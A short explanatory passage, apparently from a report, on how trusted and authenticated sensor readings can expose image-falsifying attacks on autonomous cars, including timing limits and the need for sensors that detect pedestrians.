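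A single trusted observation is enough to expose SHIFT-I if it shows that the imaginary scene differs from the real one. If the false images put a car 30 metres beyond a crossing and a trusted position sensor puts it 20 metres before the crossing, the gap is too large to be ordinary sensor error. The trusted reading must also come early enough for the car to react. At 14 metres per second, the car reaches the crossing in about 1.4 seconds, so a trusted reading every five seconds could come too late. Khazraei and Pajic apply the same principle by using occasional authenticated readings and limiting the time between them.

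The sensor must also measure what the attacker has falsified. If SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian from the images, a position sensor does not expose the attack, because the car is where the images show it. The car would need a trusted sensor that can detect people, such as a protected radar. It must also use that sensor's reading even when the reading is surprising, whereas WISER's selection rule might discard it in favour of the falsified images.
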